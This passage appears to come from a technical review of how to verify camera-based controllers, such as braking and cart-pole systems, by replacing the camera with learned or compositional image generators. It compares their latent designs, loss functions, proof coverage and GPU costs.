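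They train it on camera images with known states, using a loss with two parts. One part measures the difference between the generated image and the camera image, and gives some pixels more weight than others. Without the weights, the loss would barely penalize leaving out a small but important object. If a pole balanced on a cart is 2 pixels wide and 40 long, it covers 80 of the 9,216 pixels, so a generator that left it out would still get more than 99% of the image right. To find the pixels that matter, they cover parts of the image and measure how much the controller's action changes.

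The other part, the control-consistency loss, compares actions. The controller receives the camera image and then the generated image for the same state, and the loss grows with the difference between its two actions. Training minimises

*weighted image error + λ × action error,*

where λ sets how much the actions count.

Geng and colleagues compared this generator with a GAN on four systems: a car braking in the CARLA simulator and three standard control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum upright and driving an underpowered car up a hill). In all four, the controller turns the image directly into an action, without estimating a distance first. The GAN's latents ranged from −0.8 to 0.8 on the control tasks, the interval Katz and colleagues used for taxiing, and from −0.05 to 0.05 on the braking system.

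The deterministic generator's mean squared image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the GAN's, and its action error was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. It also made the verifier's robustness intervals 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The verifier computes one of these intervals for each box of starting states, to bound how far the system stays from breaking the property. If the whole interval is above zero, the property holds.

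The test favors a generator without latents, though. In the three control tasks, the state fully determines the image, so the latents have nothing to represent and any change they make to the image is an error. A smaller latent box would also have narrowed the GAN's intervals.

Even without latents, the images remain the main obstacle to verification, because they still change as the state varies within a cell. Geng and colleagues found that bounding the generator and controller accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess width in their computed trajectories on average, with the rest coming from the equations of motion. In a harder version of the braking system, where the starting set also covers a range of brake strengths and base decelerations, 56% of that set was still undecided after 800 seconds of computing.

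An earlier version of their paper also tried to extend the result from the generator to the camera. They ran each control task from random starting states, once with camera images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest gap between the two paths. They then used conformal prediction to get a 95% bound on that gap and widened the final set of states by that bound.

| Task | Bound on the gap | Goal after 20 steps | Successful cells certified without the bound | With the bound |
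|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.093 | Angle within 0.209 radians of upright | 85% | 13% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | Angle within 0.15 radians of upright | 93% | 65% |
| Car on a hill | 0.022 | Position of at least 0.5 | 96% | 94% |

The loss is largest where the bound takes up most of the range the goal allows. For the pole, the bound takes up 44% of the permitted angle on each side. The current version leaves this step to future work and says that its certificates hold only for the system with the generator in place of the camera.

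### What a single image leaves out

Geng and colleagues define the camera itself as a function that gives one image for each state. This is true of the control tasks, but a real camera's images also depend on light, weather and road wear. Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic generator is easier to verify but "has no variation to bound". A proof that uses such a generator covers only one appearance of the scene, so it cannot show whether the controller fails at dusk.

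In this respect the design is close to the grey-image braking proof, whose tiny latent box covers roughly one picture for each distance. This narrow coverage is easier to see in the deterministic version, which has no latents, so a reader needn't calculate a box mass to find it.

Removing the latents doesn't guarantee realistic images either. If the training images for a state differ, a generator trained on squared pixel error minimizes that error by drawing their average. Suppose half of the runway images for a state show a centreline dash with brightness 0.9, and the other half show bare asphalt with brightness 0.4. The generator would draw 0.65, the same ghost dash that a GAN can produce in the middle of its latent box. The GAN produces it only for some latent values, but here it is the only image the controller receives in that state.

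Training on absolute error instead would make the generator draw whichever version is more common. That image would be realistic, but the proof would not cover the other version. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

### Fitting the controller instead of the camera

The control-consistency loss makes sense because the generator has to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. In the earlier version of the paper, adding this loss with λ = 0.001 reduced the 95% bound on the gap between paths by 9% to 24%.

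Geng and colleagues also varied λ. When they raised it to 100, the generator fitted the given controller instead of the camera. With so much weight on the action, any image that produces the right action is good enough, even if it doesn't look like the scene.

Suppose a braking controller uses only the obstacle's shadow on the road to judge distance. With a large λ, the generator could draw the shadow and leave out the obstacle, because the controller's action would stay the same. The proof about this controller might still be right. But an engineer who later trains a better controller that looks at the obstacle could not verify it with this generator, because the images would not contain the obstacle.

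The match is also limited to the states in the training data. Odd pixel patterns might lead to the right action at 30 and 31 metres, but nothing ensures that they do at 30.5. A generator that draws a recognisable road is more likely to give sensible images in between, because a real road scene changes little over half a metre.

The pixel weights can have a milder version of the same effect. If a controller overlooks obstacles that blend into the background, covering one hardly changes its action, so those pixels get little weight and training does little to make the generator draw them accurately. The image error still counts every pixel to some extent, so a moderate λ and a minimum weight for each pixel would limit the problem. An engineer can also test for it by running a second, independently trained controller on generated and camera images. If the second controller's actions differ much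 more between generated and camera images than the first one's do, the generator has probably overfitted to the first controller.

Akinwande and colleagues avoid the risk by training on the images alone, but they give up the extra accuracy where the controller is sensitive.

### Latents that stand for a condition

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* that learned latents are of limited use for safety verification because they do not correspond directly to physical quantities. They propose organising the latents by physical meaning. Akinwande and colleagues do this for the colour braking system, with a single latent z for the sun's angle above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees.

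Their generator handles the state first. A linear layer turns the distance into 32 small maps of 4 × 4 values, and three further stages enlarge these into eight maps of 32 × 32 values. Only then does the sun's height enter. It changes each map h to

*(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),*

where γ(z) and β(z) are numbers that depend linearly on z. Each map has its own pair of numbers, which apply equally at every position. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.7, so the map gets brighter and its contrast rises by half. The generator then combines the eight maps into red, green and blue, adjusts each colour in the same way, and applies a function that keeps the values between −1 and 1.

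This arrangement ties the shapes in the image to the distance and uses the latent mostly for appearance. A mismatched state is less likely because changing the sun's height can't easily move the obstacle. Serrano and colleagues had this kind of problem with a latent that was meant to control a gap in a lane marking but could also shift the line.

The formula also limits the lighting the generator can draw. At a fixed distance, each colour value before the generator's last step is a quadratic function of the sun's height, because the generator multiplies by the latent twice. A quadratic changes direction at most once, so as the sun rises, a pixel can darken and then brighten but can't darken again. The generator therefore can't reproduce the shadows of two trees that cross the same patch of road one after the other. This may matter little at 32 × 32 pixels.

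The main benefit of physical latents is that a person can understand which conditions the box covers. An interval from 0 to 90 degrees covers every height of the sun above the horizon and excludes night, but a reader can't tell what an interval from −0.8 to 0.8 on an unlabelled latent covers. A car could also check while driving whether the sun's height is within the interval, since the time and the car's location determine that height.

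Because the simulator can reproduce any sun height, a researcher could also compare the two across the whole box. Doing this at intervals of 10 centimetres and one degree would take about 54,600 images, roughly four times the 13,056 that Akinwande and colleagues collected.

### What the sun's height does not cover

The box does not include clouds, rain, worn paint or changes in the sun's compass direction, although a low sun ahead affects a camera very differently from a low sun behind it. All the training images come from one CARLA town. The other generators that Akinwande and colleagues built, for the taxiing and grey-image braking systems, have no physical latents.

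Adding more physical latents would help, but each one needs a number that someone can measure or set, such as sun height or rainfall. Dirt on a lens or the pattern of skid marks on a runway would need many numbers, and researchers can't add a latent for a condition they haven't thought of. An unlabelled latent can capture variation that nobody thought to name, if that variation occurs in the training images.

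Akinwande and colleagues gave their colour generator the true sun height for each test frame, which may partly explain why it scored much higher than the GAN on structural similarity. On the grey images, where neither generator received lighting information, the gap was smaller but still large.

They trained and tested the generator only on simulated frames, with no formal link to a real camera, and suggest training on real camera data next. The labels for the sun's height, at least, would be easy to get from the time and place of each photograph.

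### Verifying the colour braking system

The colour GAN has 3.86 million parameters, and its verification problem does not fit in the memory of an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. Akinwande and colleagues' generator has 28,591 parameters. They have used it to resolve more than 80% of the colour grid so far, in 550 GPU-hours. They have tried and failed to resolve only three of the remaining cells. They estimate that the whole grid will take about 3,600 GPU-hours, because the last cells on the grey-image grid took by far the most GPU time.

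In the car they verified, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original benchmark's distance estimator, an attention network of 1.73 million parameters, with a convolutional network of 98,000. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size, even though the attention network's distance errors were less than half as large. A smaller generator therefore solves only part of the computing problem, because the controller's own network must also be easy to bound.

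### Images built from known parts

Some researchers avoid learned image generators. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, cut a scene into parts, such as the two links of a robot arm, calculate how each part moves in the image as the state changes, and layer the parts in order over the background. At each pixel, a part with opacity α contributes α times its own brightness and lets through 1 − α of the brightness behind it. Because every step is an explicit formula, they can compute bounds that contain every image of the scene.

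Estornell and colleagues point out that methods using learned generators may not give true outer bounds on what the system can do. Their method does if the scene consists of parts that move in this way, as it does in the simple control tasks they tested, including the cart and the pendulum. A road with changing light and traffic would need a part and a formula for everything in view. Their general definition also allows changes in brightness and contrast, much like the adjustment for the sun's height, but they consider only movement.

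*Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a scene reconstructed from photographs as many coloured, partly transparent blobs (Gaussian splats). It computes bounds on every image a camera could take of that scene from a continuous range of positions. A person can interpret this range too, for instance as a camera shifting sideways by up to 10 centimetres. But the bounds hold for the reconstructed scene, so reconstruction errors are still generator artifacts.

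### A diffusion generator

Ma and colleagues tried a diffusion model in place of a GAN on their simulated runway. A small network expands a short latent vector into a noisy image, and the diffusion model then predicts the noise and subtracts it. The controllers they trained this way earned lower rewards and had weaker verified safety bounds than those trained with a GAN, although diffusion models produce more realistic images than GANs in many other uses.

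This doesn't show that diffusion models are worse stand-ins for a camera. Ma and colleagues trained a separate controller with each generator, so the difference could come from the controllers. The bounds could also be weaker because the diffusion generator produced more varied images, which are harder for a safe controller to handle. Their diffusion model removes the noise in one step, whereas diffusion models usually take many steps, which would be much harder to verify because the verifier would have to bound the network once for each.

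### Comparing the designs

| | GAN with unlabelled latents | No latents | Physical latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the box? | No | There is no box | Yes, as a range of sun heights |
| Are the images plausible? | Mostly, with artifacts in parts of the box | Yes if the state fixes the image, otherwise possibly blurred averages | More faithful than the GAN's in simulation, but with simplified shadows |
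| What variation is missing? | Hard to tell without testing | All variation within a state | Everything except the sun's height |
| Can a verifier cope? | On the grey braking images, but not on the colour ones | Yes on small systems, though it leaves many cells undecided on the harder braking system | On over 80% of the colour grid so far |

Removing the latents eliminates two causes of spurious counterexamples: artifacts from unusual corners of the latent box and impossible sequences of latents. A physical latent, such as the sun's height, reduces the artifacts because every value in the box corresponds to a condition the simulator can produce. It doesn't prevent impossible sequences, because the proof allows the sun's height to change at every step.

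Neither design rules out mismatched states, because both learn the link between state and image from examples.

Both can also give a proof that covers very little of what a real camera sees. With physical latents this gap is easy to spot, which helps someone deciding whether to trust the car. For example, a proof for sun heights from 0 to 90 degrees clearly does not cover rain. With unlabelled latents, an engineer would have to search the generated images for rain.

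Combining the two approaches could remove the impossible sequences. In Geng and colleagues' harder braking system, brake strength is a dimension of the starting set, so the verifier splits its range into pieces and follows each piece through the whole run. An engineer could treat the sun's height the same way, keeping it constant during each run. Splitting the height into ten intervals would require ten proofs per cell. At the current time per proof, that would raise the estimate for the colour grid from 3,600 to 36,000 GPU-hours, though each proof should be easier because the light varies less.
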